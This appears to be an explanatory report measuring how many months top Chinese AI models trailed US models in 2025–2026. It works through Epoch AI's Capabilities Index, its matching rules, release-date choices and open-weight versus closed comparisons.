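# How many months leading Chinese AI models trailed US models, 2025–2026

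## What it means to say that Chinese models are months behind

Companies in the United States and China both build large AI models, programs that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, every model to hold the top score since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese companies reach the same scores later, and commentators usually express the difference as a delay in months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that, on dozens of tests taken together, the top Chinese models reach a level that US models had reached six and a half months earlier.

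Saying that Chinese models are months behind compares two dates. To measure the delay, someone scores many models on one scale, takes the best Chinese score, and looks up when US models were at that level. Trackers are organizations that do this for many developers over time. They disagree partly because they measure different things and partly because the delay changes from week to week, even when neither country speeds up or slows down.

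### The developers and their releases

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, makes GLM. DeepSeek names its models after itself. The main US developers are OpenAI (the GPT models and o3), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). Other firms that matter at times include Xiaomi in China and Meta and xAI in the United States.

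| Period | Chinese releases | US releases |
|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (20 Jan), DeepSeek-V3 update (24 Mar) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Gemini 2.5 Pro preview (25 Mar) |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | Qwen3 (29 Apr), DeepSeek-R1 update (28 May) | o3 (16 Apr), Claude Opus 4 (22 May) |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | Kimi K2 (11 Jul), GLM-4.5 (late Jul or early Aug), DeepSeek-V3.1 (21 Aug), Qwen3-Max (24 Sep) | GPT-5 (7 Aug), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep) |
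| Oct–Dec 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (6 Nov), DeepSeek-V3.2 (1 Dec), GLM-4.7 (22 Dec) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (27 Jan), GLM-5 (11 Feb), Qwen3.5 Plus (16 Feb) | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar) |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (20 Apr), DeepSeek V4 preview (Apr), GLM-5.2 (Jun) | Claude Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) |
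| Jul–Sep 2026 | Kimi K3 (16 Jul), Qwen3.8 (3 Aug), GLM-5.3 (Aug), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Sep) | GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), Claude Opus 5.5 (22 Sep), Gemini 4 Argon (30 Sep) |
| Oct–Dec 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (24 Oct), Qwen4-Max (16 Nov) | Claude Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) |

The exact dates up to April 2026 come from the data tables that Epoch AI publishes with its comparisons. The months for DeepSeek's V4 preview, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 come from ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The Qwen3.8 date comes from TechNode's *Alibaba launches next-gen Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026), and the month of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), scaling01 wrote about Kimi K3 a day after its announcement, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6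 Sol were already available for comparison. The dates of the three US launches in September 2026 come from AFP ("OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra"), Reuters ("Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5") and 9to5Google ("Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model").

Most of the Chinese models in the table are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A closed model stays with its developer, and customers can use it only through the developer's service or licensed hosts. Epoch AI points out that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the frontier US models are closed. Writers therefore often treat "open against closed" and "China against the United States" as the same comparison, but both countries have exceptions. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.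 Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), and a few weeks later released the weights of a smaller model in the same family, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Stan contrasts Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships, but Epoch AI's table lists Qwen3-Max as already closed in September 2025. A tracker that compares only open-weight models with closed ones therefore leaves some of Alibaba's strongest models out of the "Chinese" side.

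### Reading the gap across and upwards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A composite index combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one number. Two examples are Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) and the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On any benchmark or index, the frontier is the best score of any model released up to a given date. It stays flat until a model with a higher score is released, then jumps to that score.

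Suppose US developers raise the frontier by 4 points every three months: to 100 on 1 January, 104 on 1 April, 108 on 1 July and 112 on 1 October. The best Chinese score reaches 100 on 1 June, 104 on 1 September and 108 on 1 December. Chinese models reach each of these three scores five months after US models, so the Chinese staircase has the same shape as the American one but sits five months to the right.

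| Date | US frontier | Best Chinese score | Lag (months) | Score gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 104 | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 July | 108 | 100 | 6 | 8 |
| 31 August | 108 | 100 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 September | 108 | 104 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 October | 112 | 104 | 6 | 8 |
| 30 November | 112 | 104 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 December | 112 | 108 | 5 | 4 |

The horizontal distance between the staircases is the lag, the time between a US model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. On 1 June the Chinese staircase is at 100, which the US staircase reached on 1 January, so the lag is five months. The vertical distance is the score gap. The US staircase is at 104 on 1 June, so the gap is 4 points.

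The lag and the score gap respond to different events. When the US developer releases its model on 1 July, the score gap doubles, but the lag is six months, as it would have been without the release. The same thing happened at the real frontier on 9 November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 raised the ECI record from 169 to 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Every Chinese model fell 5 points further behind the record that day (arithmetic), but the date on which US models had first reached the best Chinese score did not change.

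### Why the lag rises and falls

Between Chinese releases, the lag grows by one day every day, because the best Chinese score stays the same while the US model that first reached it gets older. In the example, the lag grows from five months on 1 June to eight on 31 August, then falls back to five on 1 September, when a new Chinese model is released. The drop equals the time the US frontier took to rise from the old Chinese score to the new one, which here is the three months from 1 January to 1 April. A Chinese model that doesn't beat the best earlier Chinese score doesn't reduce the lag.

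From the same pair of curves, with neither side speeding up or slowing down, an analyst who measures the gap on the day a Chinese model launches gets five months, one who measures the evening before gets eight, and one who averages over the whole cycle gets six and a half. All three figures are correct, but most people ask about the gap on launch day, when it is smallest. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks, compared with what Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute called the conventional wisdom of six to eight months. Even if a couple of weeks was right for that July, it should not go into a series with yearly averages, because the two kinds of figure would differ even if the underlying pace stayed the same.

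Ranges are similarly ambiguous. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the US lead at six to nine months in June 2026. This range could express doubt about a single number, or it could describe a lag that varies by three months between releases.

The lag is also a backward-looking measure. In the example, the six-month lag on 1 July is the age of a US score that China has already matched. Nobody can know on that date when a Chinese model will reach the current US score of 108, so that delay can be measured only once one does.

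### A steady lag with a growing score gap

Suppose that in some later year each US release adds 8 points in place of 4, and that Chinese developers go on matching each one exactly five months later. Every lag in the example's table stays the same. Every score gap doubles, from 4 and 8 points to 8 and 16. For a frontier that rises at a roughly steady rate, the relation is

score gap ≈ points gained per month × lag in months.

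Progress at the frontier has accelerated since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At those rates, a constant lag of seven months would equal 3.5 points at the slower pace and about 8 points at the faster one. A constant gap of 8 points would equal a lag of sixteen months at the slower pace and just under seven at the faster one. The same releases could therefore show China falling further behind in points but not in months. Anyone who asks whether the lag shrank has to measure it in months throughout.

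### What every tracker has to decide

Anyone measuring the gap in months has to choose what to score, when one model counts as matching another, and which dates to count from.

The choice of test can reverse the order of two models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has AI agents carry out tasks in a computer's command line, Moonshot reported a score of 65.7 per cent for its Kimi K3.1 Pro and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A tracker that used only that test would put China ahead of OpenAI's flagship. A month later, OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked above the same Kimi model on the composite Intelligence Index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A single strong result has less effect on a composite score, but the index's makers still choose which benchmarks to include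 and whether to use held-out tests, whose questions are kept private so that developers cannot train on them.

The lag also depends on the matching rule, the test for deciding that a later model has caught up. Suppose the Chinese model of 1 September in the invented example scores 103.5 instead of 104. Under a strict rule, it has matched only the US model of 1 January, and the lag that day is eight months. Under a rule that treats scores within one point as equal, it has matched the US model of 1 April, and the lag is five months. Under the strict rule, losing half a point adds three months to the lag, the full interval between the two US models. Real scores are uncertain by more than half a point. Epoch AI's table gives Kimi K2 Thinking an ECI of about 145, with a confidence interval from 142.8 to 147.0.

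A rule for measuring lag must also specify the start date. In the example, US developers reached a score of 100 on 1 January and exceeded it on 1 April. If a Chinese model scores 100 on 1 June, the lag is five months counted from 1 January but two months counted from 1 April. Counting from 1 January fits the definition of lag given above, but a tracker may count from the later date, which gives lower figures for the same releases.

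A Chinese model's measured lag depends partly on which dates count as releases, though for many models the possible dates are only days apart. Epoch AI's table lists GLM-4.5 under 27 July, 3 August and 5 August 2025, depending on the row and column. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users on 24 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Alibaba began a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and made the model generally available on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). The difference is larger for OpenAI's o3, for which Epoch AI's table gives a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Using the later date shortens the lag of any Chinese model that matches o3 by almost four months.

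Some would start the count even earlier, when the developer finishes a model. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Kimi K2.6 on the Intelligence Index and put the gap at under two months by release date. (Epoch AI's dates for the two models are 74 days apart, or about two and a half months.) A reply argued that the true gap was about six months because Anthropic was already using Mythos internally in February 2026. The original comment had expressly excluded Mythos.

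Published estimates of the gap depend on choices like these. Artificial Analysis put it at less than three months, while Epoch AI found an average of seven months since 2023. A US government evaluation found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, as Инк (2026) reported. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware thought a gap of nine months was possible.

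## Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries

Epoch AI publishes the score of every model behind its seven-month average, so anyone can check it. By its count, the lag since 2023 had ranged from four to 14 months, US models had had the top score throughout, and no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3 of April 2025. The comparison dates from about the turn of 2026. Its newest model is Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released on 17 December 2025, and it does not include Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released on 27 January 2026. Recalculated from the scores, the lag was about four months in late July 2025 and more than eight in December.

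### How the index scores a model

A benchmark that separates the best models one year is too easy for all of them the next, so an old model and a new one may have no test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by estimating the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model together. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through a third that shares tests with both. The idea comes from item response theory, which is used in educational testing to compare students who sat different exams.

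Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b [C_m − D_b]) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b [C_m − D_b])).

C_m is the capability of model m, reported as its ECI. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope, α_b, sets how fast the expected score rises as capability passes difficulty.

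ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.21 and 0.08. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25 per cent on ARC-AGI and 39 per cent on WeirdML, while one with an ECI of 150 should score 72 and 59 per cent. Raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Because its slope is steeper, ARC-AGI is much better at telling apart models near 145, where the best Chinese models of late 2025 stood.

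In the original paper, Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They started every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then used least squares, with a small penalty on large values, to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The fit doesn't use release dates, computing power or the developer's country, so the capability estimates don't depend on any assumption about a gap between countries.

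The formula uses only the differences between capabilities and difficulties, so adding ten to all of them doesn't change its predictions. Neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes, so the scale has to be set separately. Ho and colleagues set it with one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The ECI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The conversion is linear, and the two models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. This gives o3 a calculated score of 146.7, compared with 146.76 in the table behind the US–China comparison.

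The launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, assigned the score of 150 to GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, but in practice each model has one score for all its settings. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI models, the index takes a model's best result on each benchmark across settings and providers, and rescales results so that random guessing scores zero.

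An ECI value is meaningful only in comparison with other ECI values. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a rule of thumb from the time of the launch that a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

Every score has an interval except the two fixed points, whose values are a choice. The other intervals describe a model's position relative to those two points. Until at least September 2026, Epoch AI built its intervals by refitting the index on 500 bootstrap samples of the data and measuring the spread of the results. It now uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model, and reports the mean and the 5th and 95th percentiles of those values. The intervals in the US–China comparison predate this change.

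Models with results on fewer than four benchmarks get no ECI score, which is probably why the table lists none for GLM-4.5, one of the main Chinese releases of summer 2025. GLM-4.6 also had no score at first but later received 141.3.

The index's inputs come from tests that Epoch AI runs itself, independent leaderboards and developers' own reports. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering results and relies on the other two sources to reduce the effect. A more basic limit is that one number can't describe a model that is good at some things and bad at others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat the index's predictions on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but fell short of them on GeoBench, which tests work with images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A single figure for the lag between two countries has the same problem,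 since it could be right on average but wrong for coding.

### From scores to months

Epoch AI gets from scores to months in four steps:

1. For each country, it lists the models that had the highest ECI of any model from that country when they came out.
2. It drops the first model on each list, Meta's LLaMA-65B for the United States and Baichuan1-7B, from the start-up Baichuan, for China. The data start in January 2023, so the first model in them is a record-holder by default, and probably wasn't at the true frontier.
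3. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and asks how long ago the leading US model was last at or below that score. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.
4. It averages the answers over all the days that have one.

The second step shortens the period that the average covers. Without LLaMA-65B, the lowest remaining US record is GPT-4's 125.76, from March 2023. The best Chinese model of 2023, Yi-34B, scored 117.26, too low to match any remaining US record. The first Chinese model with a measured lag is DeepSeek-V2, in May 2024. The average "since 2023" therefore covers only about nineteen months of comparisons, from May 2024 to December 2025. Before then, the scores show only that China had not yet matched GPT-4.

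DeepSeek-V2 also needed the one-point rule to match GPT-4, because its score of 125.54 was slightly lower. Near the midpoint of the curve, one ECI point equals about five percentage points on ARC-AGI and two on WeirdML (calculated from the slopes). Differences of that size between two runs of the same test are not unusual, so the tolerance is reasonable.

Epoch's wording for step three, "the last time the leading US model was the same or worse", leaves some doubt about where the count starts. GPT-4 kept the US record until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. A literal reading would count from then until DeepSeek-V2's release on 7 May, a lag of just over two months. Epoch reports 14 months for this match, which is the time since GPT-4's release. The count therefore starts when the matched US model came out, which fits the usual meaning of the lag.

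The published range fits a simple procedure in which each new Chinese record sets the lag, which then stays the same until the next record. A lag that grew every day wouldn't fit the range either, because the 14 months of early May 2024 would have become 18 by 18 September, the day before Alibaba released the next Chinese record. That is well above Epoch's maximum. The table reconstructs the simple procedure, with lags calculated from Epoch's scores and dates.

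| New Chinese record | Released | ECI | US record matched | Released | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 125.54 | GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 Sep 2024 | 129.26 | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | 136.51 | o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.33 | o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B (April) | 29 Apr 2025 | 139.35 | o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 7.5 |
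| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 141.75 | o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (July) | 25 Jul 2025 | 145.26 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | 25 Mar 2025 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 24 Sep 2025 | 145.28 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | 25 Mar 2025 | 6.0 |

These lags average 6.9 months when weighted by the number of days each record stood, up to 17 December 2025. If the lag were counted as growing daily, the average would be 8.4 months. DeepSeek-V3's lag of 3.4 months is below the published minimum of four. Epoch gave that model a single score covering both the December version and a March 2025 update. If the calculation used the March date, the model set no record, the minimum becomes the 4.0 months of July 2025, and the average stays at 6.9. This reconstruction reproduces all three published numbers, though Epoch's code may differ in detail.

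If this is right, "seven months" is an average of lags measured on the days Chinese models launched, when the lag is usually shortest. Qwen3-Max was an exception. It beat the July Qwen3 by only 0.02 points and matched the same US model, so the recorded lag rose from four months to six. For an ordinary day between releases, the better estimate from the same data is 8.4 months.

DeepSeek-V2's 13.8-month lag, which stood for 135 of the 589 days, also raises the average considerably. The recorded lags from September 2024 onwards average 4.8 months (arithmetic). The 13.8-month figure depends on a very small difference in scores. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.57, which is 1.03 points above DeepSeek-V2. If it had scored 0.03 points lower, the one-point rule would have made it the matched model, and the lag that day would have been 2.2 months. The fall from 14 months to four is therefore not reliable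 evidence of a trend.

### The scores of 2025

The table lists the main Chinese releases of 2025 alongside the US models relevant to the comparison. The last column gives the ECI scores that Epoch AI computed from data as of 1 September 2026. A model's score can change between editions even if nobody has retested it, because Epoch AI refits all the scores together when it adds new results.

| Model | Released | ECI in the comparison | Interval | ECI in September 2026 |
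|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese models** | | | | |
| Qwen3-235B (April) | 29 Apr | 139.35 | 134.2–141.3 | 139.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May | 141.75 | 139.0–143.8 | 141.97 |
| Kimi K2 | 11 Jul | 140.37 | 137.4–142.5 | 140.58 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (July) | 25 Jul | 145.26 | 141.9–148.4 | 144.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21 Aug | 138.53 | 135.1–143.0 | no score |
| Qwen3-Max | 24 Sep | 145.28 | 139.8–153.2 | 143.82 |
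| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov | 145.05 | 142.8–147.0 | 146.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 Dec | 144.60 | 141.0–147.2 | 146.47 |
| **US models** | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | 25 Mar | 144.03 | 141.8–146.1 | 144.63 |
| o3 | 16 Apr | 146.76 | 144.5–148.8 | 147.06 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun | 148.75 | 145.6–154.0 | 147.51 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug | 150.00 | fixed | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov | 153.99 | 151.5–159.4 | 153.06 |
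| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec | 152.03 | 148.8–157.2 | 153.31 |

Only two of the eight Chinese releases, DeepSeek-R1-0528 in May and the July version of Qwen3, raised the Chinese record by more than a few hundredths of a point. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both scored below the earlier DeepSeek-R1-0528, so neither shortened the lag. The same was true of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, based on the scores at the time.

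### The lag from July to December 2025

On 25 July the best Chinese score rose from 141.75 to 145.26, enough to match the 144.03 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March. This put the lag at four months, the lowest in 2025. The Chinese score was 1.5 points below o3's, half a point outside the tolerance for a match, and 3.5 points below the US record, held by o3-pro.

The best Chinese score then stopped rising. Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 all scored around 145, matching Gemini 2.5 Pro but no newer US model. The best US score rose from 148.75 to 150 with GPT-5 in August and to 153.99 with Gemini 3 Pro in November. When DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December, the lag was 8.2 months, about twice what it had been in July, and the score gap had grown from 3.5 points to 8.7. At Epoch AI's five points per doubling, the July gap corresponds to tasks about 1.6 times as long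 and the December gap to tasks about 3.3 times as long. The slope from the later fit gives an expected ARC-AGI score of 49 per cent for the best Chinese model on both dates, compared with 67 per cent in July and 86 per cent in December for the best US model (all calculated).

Launch timing can't explain this, because 25 July and 1 December were both launch days. The lag in December was long because the new flagship model did not set a new record.

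There was also a stall in the first half of the year, though. The table shows the lag and the score gap through 2025. The lag is counted from the release of the matched US model, so it grows by one day each day. All figures in the table are calculated.

| Date in 2025 | What had just happened | Lag (months) | Score gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek released R1 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
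| 27 May | Four months without a real Chinese advance | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 28 May | DeepSeek released R1-0528 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 24 July | Eve of the July Qwen3 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| 25 July | Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 24 September | Alibaba released Qwen3-Max | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| 1 December | DeepSeek released V3.2 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| 31 December | End of the year | 9.2 | 8.7 |

The lag was 8.4 months in late May 2025 and 9.2 months at the end of December. The December lag was the longest since September 2024, but by less than a month. Across all days, the lag averaged 6.0 months in the first half of 2025 and 6.6 in the second. The long-run mean therefore hides a widening from the year's shortest lag to its longest in about five months. However, that widening started from a day when the lag was unusually short, and the December lag was only 0.8 months longer than the one in late May.

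The lag still grows if it is counted from 16 April, when o3 put the US frontier out of reach of Chinese models, but its size changes, to 3.3 months on 25 July and 7.5 months on 1 December.

The tolerance matters more, because so many scores are close to its limit. On the revised scores, Kimi K2 Thinking is 0.95 points behind o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 is 0.59 behind, so both now count as matching it. DeepSeek-V3.2's lag on its launch day shrinks from 8.2 months to 7.5, counted from o3's release in April rather than its announcement the previous December. The best Chinese score also rose by 1.7 points between the July Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, where the earlier edition showed no gain. The US record rose much more on the same revised scale, by 7.6 points between late July and mid-December, to the 155.07 of GPT-5.2 Pro, which now has its own score. The gap between the best US and Chinese scores therefore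 grew from 2.7 points to 8.6, nearly the same widening as in the earlier edition. No Chinese model scored above o3 until Kimi K2.5 in January 2026.

Qwen3-Max, which nominally held the Chinese record at the end of 2025, has the least certain score in the comparison. Its interval runs from 139.8 to 153.2. By this report's arithmetic, a score at the bottom of that range would only match o1-mini, putting China about a year behind, while a score at the top would beat every US model then available, including GPT-5, and put China ahead. The revised edition lowered the model's score by 1.5 points and widened its interval to 140.5 to 157.8. This uncertainty has little effect on the estimated lag, because without Qwen3-Max the July Qwen3 holds the record at almost the same score, and the December lag is still 8.2 months.

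Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to benchmarks. If so, the index overrates those models, including most of the Chinese models here, and understates how far they trail closed ones. There is no estimate of the size of this effect, so the seven-month ECI lag can't be corrected for it, but it is a reason to think the lag is more likely too short than too long.

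## Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models

Epoch AI also uses the index to compare models that anyone can download with those that are closed, regardless of country. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. Under the rules of the US–China comparison, Chinese models still trailed by seven months over the same period (calculated), matching their overall average. The four-month figure is lower because Epoch AI used a more generous test of when one model has caught up with another and started the count from a later date.

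### Open models as a stand-in for Chinese ones

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the comparison can substitute for one between Chinese and US models, but it was a poor substitute before 2025. In the summer of 2024, the strongest open-weight model was Llama 3.1-405B, from the US company Meta. Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. The best Chinese model that summer, Qwen2-72B, scored 3.6 points lower than Llama (calculated from later scores). In Epoch AI's data up to September 2026, every new open-weight record since DeepSeek-V3's release in December 2024 has come from China.

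Three of the exceptions since then, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Max, made little difference. In the May data, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, five points below the open Qwen3 of July 2025, which also outscored Qwen3-Max. Qwen 3.6 Max scored lower than the open Kimi K2.6, which came out on the same day.

Two other Qwen models affected the comparison more. Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through Alibaba's service, held the Chinese record for a week in spring 2026. Qwen3.7-Max, the next in the closed Max line, took the record on 19 May with 153.6 points, and no open-weight model passed it until Kimi K3 in July. For those two months, a comparison limited to open models understated the best Chinese score by 1.5 to 2.5 points (calculated).

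### Three months in October, four in May

Epoch AI's first estimate, from October 2025, has a headline lag of three months. Its method note gives an average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and a score gap of 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The estimate covers January 2023 to October 2025, so part of it reflects the gap between Meta and OpenAI.

Epoch AI warned at the time that the gap probably looked larger than it was, because several open models didn't yet have scores. The best open model with a score was DeepSeek-R1-0528, at 139.6, more than ten points behind GPT-5. Epoch AI expected gpt-oss-120b to do better, but it later scored slightly below the DeepSeek model. The important omission was the July version of Qwen3, which later scored 145.8, about four points behind GPT-5.

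Epoch AI's May estimate of the gap is four months and 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11 points. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI describes the gap as slightly larger than in October, but it calculated the two averages differently. In October it averaged, across scores, how long open models took to reach each score after closed models did. In May it averaged, across days, how much earlier closed models had reached the level open models had on that day.

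Those methods can give different lags for the same pair of curves. In the invented example from earlier, where the Chinese staircase sits five months to the right of the American one, October's method gives five months. May's gives three and a half, because it counts from the day before a better US model replaced the matched one. The estimates also cover different periods, and four months is well inside October's interval. The two estimates therefore don't show that the lag grew.

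### When 5 per cent is enough

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI. It then found the last day on which the ECI record-holder was not significantly better than that model, and counted the days since.

Epoch AI also uses the bootstrap samples behind the index's intervals to define "significantly better". Each sample is drawn at random from the benchmark results, with some results repeated and others missing, so every model's score varies slightly between samples. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the earlier record-holder in at least 5 per cent of the samples, or 25 of the usual 500.

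Both scores in a comparison have to come from the same sample. A sample that favours recent models raises all their scores together, and the published intervals include that shared movement. In the May data, GPT-5's interval runs from 146.4 to 157.6, even though its score is 150 by definition. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. Comparing the intervals would make most of the recent models look indistinguishable. Within a single sample, the shared movement largely cancels, leaving the uncertainty about which of the two models is better.

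The rule favours open models in close cases, because a closed model keeps its lead only if it wins more than 95 per cent of the samples. This can shorten an open model's measured lag by months. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, about two points less than GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which held the record in autumn 2025. The published scores imply that K2.5 was counted as level with both, since the average lag could hardly have fallen to four months otherwise. In that case, K2.5 trailed by 2.3 months at launch, counted from the day before Gemini 3 Pro took the record. If it had to beat GPT-5 outright, the lag was 5.7 months.

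Poor data also shorten the estimated lag, because the less certain an open model's score is, the more often it will beat a stronger model by chance. Qwen3-Max scored 144.9 in the May data, but its interval reached 159.4, so it would probably have counted as level with GPT-5 if Alibaba had released the weights.

Epoch AI reports that the average would rise to six months if an open model's score had to exceed the score it was matching. Recalculating from the published scores gives nearly seven months, so the code may differ a little from the description. Either way, the stricter rule adds at least two months, which is twice the difference between the October and May estimates.

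The starting date explains more of the difference from the seven-month Chinese average. The US–China comparison appears to measure the lag from the release of the matched model. Measuring from that date, with a one-point tolerance and the closed Qwen models included, gives an average lag of 7.0 months from 1 January to 28 May (calculated from the September 2026 scores). This is almost exactly the average Epoch AI found for the earlier period.

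### The Chinese releases of 2026

The table gives the scores in the data used for the May estimate and in Epoch AI's data of 1 September, with intervals in brackets. The dates are from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released in 2026 | ECI in May | ECI in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) | 148.2 (146.7–149.4) |
| GLM-5 | 11 Feb | 146.6 (143.9–153.0) | 146.2 (144.5–147.9) |
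| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 16 Feb | 146.1 (143.0–153.0) | 147.2 (145.1–148.2) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 Mar | 149.1 (145.5–156.2) | 149.4 (147.5–151.4) |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 Apr | 149.9 (147.6–157.1) | 150.9 (149.3–152.0) |
| Qwen 3.6 Max preview | 20 Apr | 150.2 (147.0–159.1) | 149.3 (147.9–152.2) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr | 151.6 (148.4–159.3) | 151.0 (149.4–152.6) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 Apr | no score | 149.2 (147.5–151.2) |
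| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | – | 153.6 (151.9–155.6) |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 Jun | – | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul | – | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 Aug | – | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 13 Aug | – | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the obvious omission from the May data, but leaving it out didn't affect the estimate. It later scored nearly two points lower than Kimi K2.6, so it would never have been the best open model.

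From Kimi K2.5 in January to GLM-5.2 in June, the best open-weight score rose by 3.8 points and the frontier score rose by 7.4, so the gap grew from 6.9 points to 10.5. The lag in months grew much less. Under the strict rule, which counts from the last day before a better US model appeared, the lag was 5.7 months when K2.5 came out, 5.1 for Kimi K2.6 and 6.9 for GLM-5.2 (all calculated from the September scores).

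### How far behind was Kimi K2.6?

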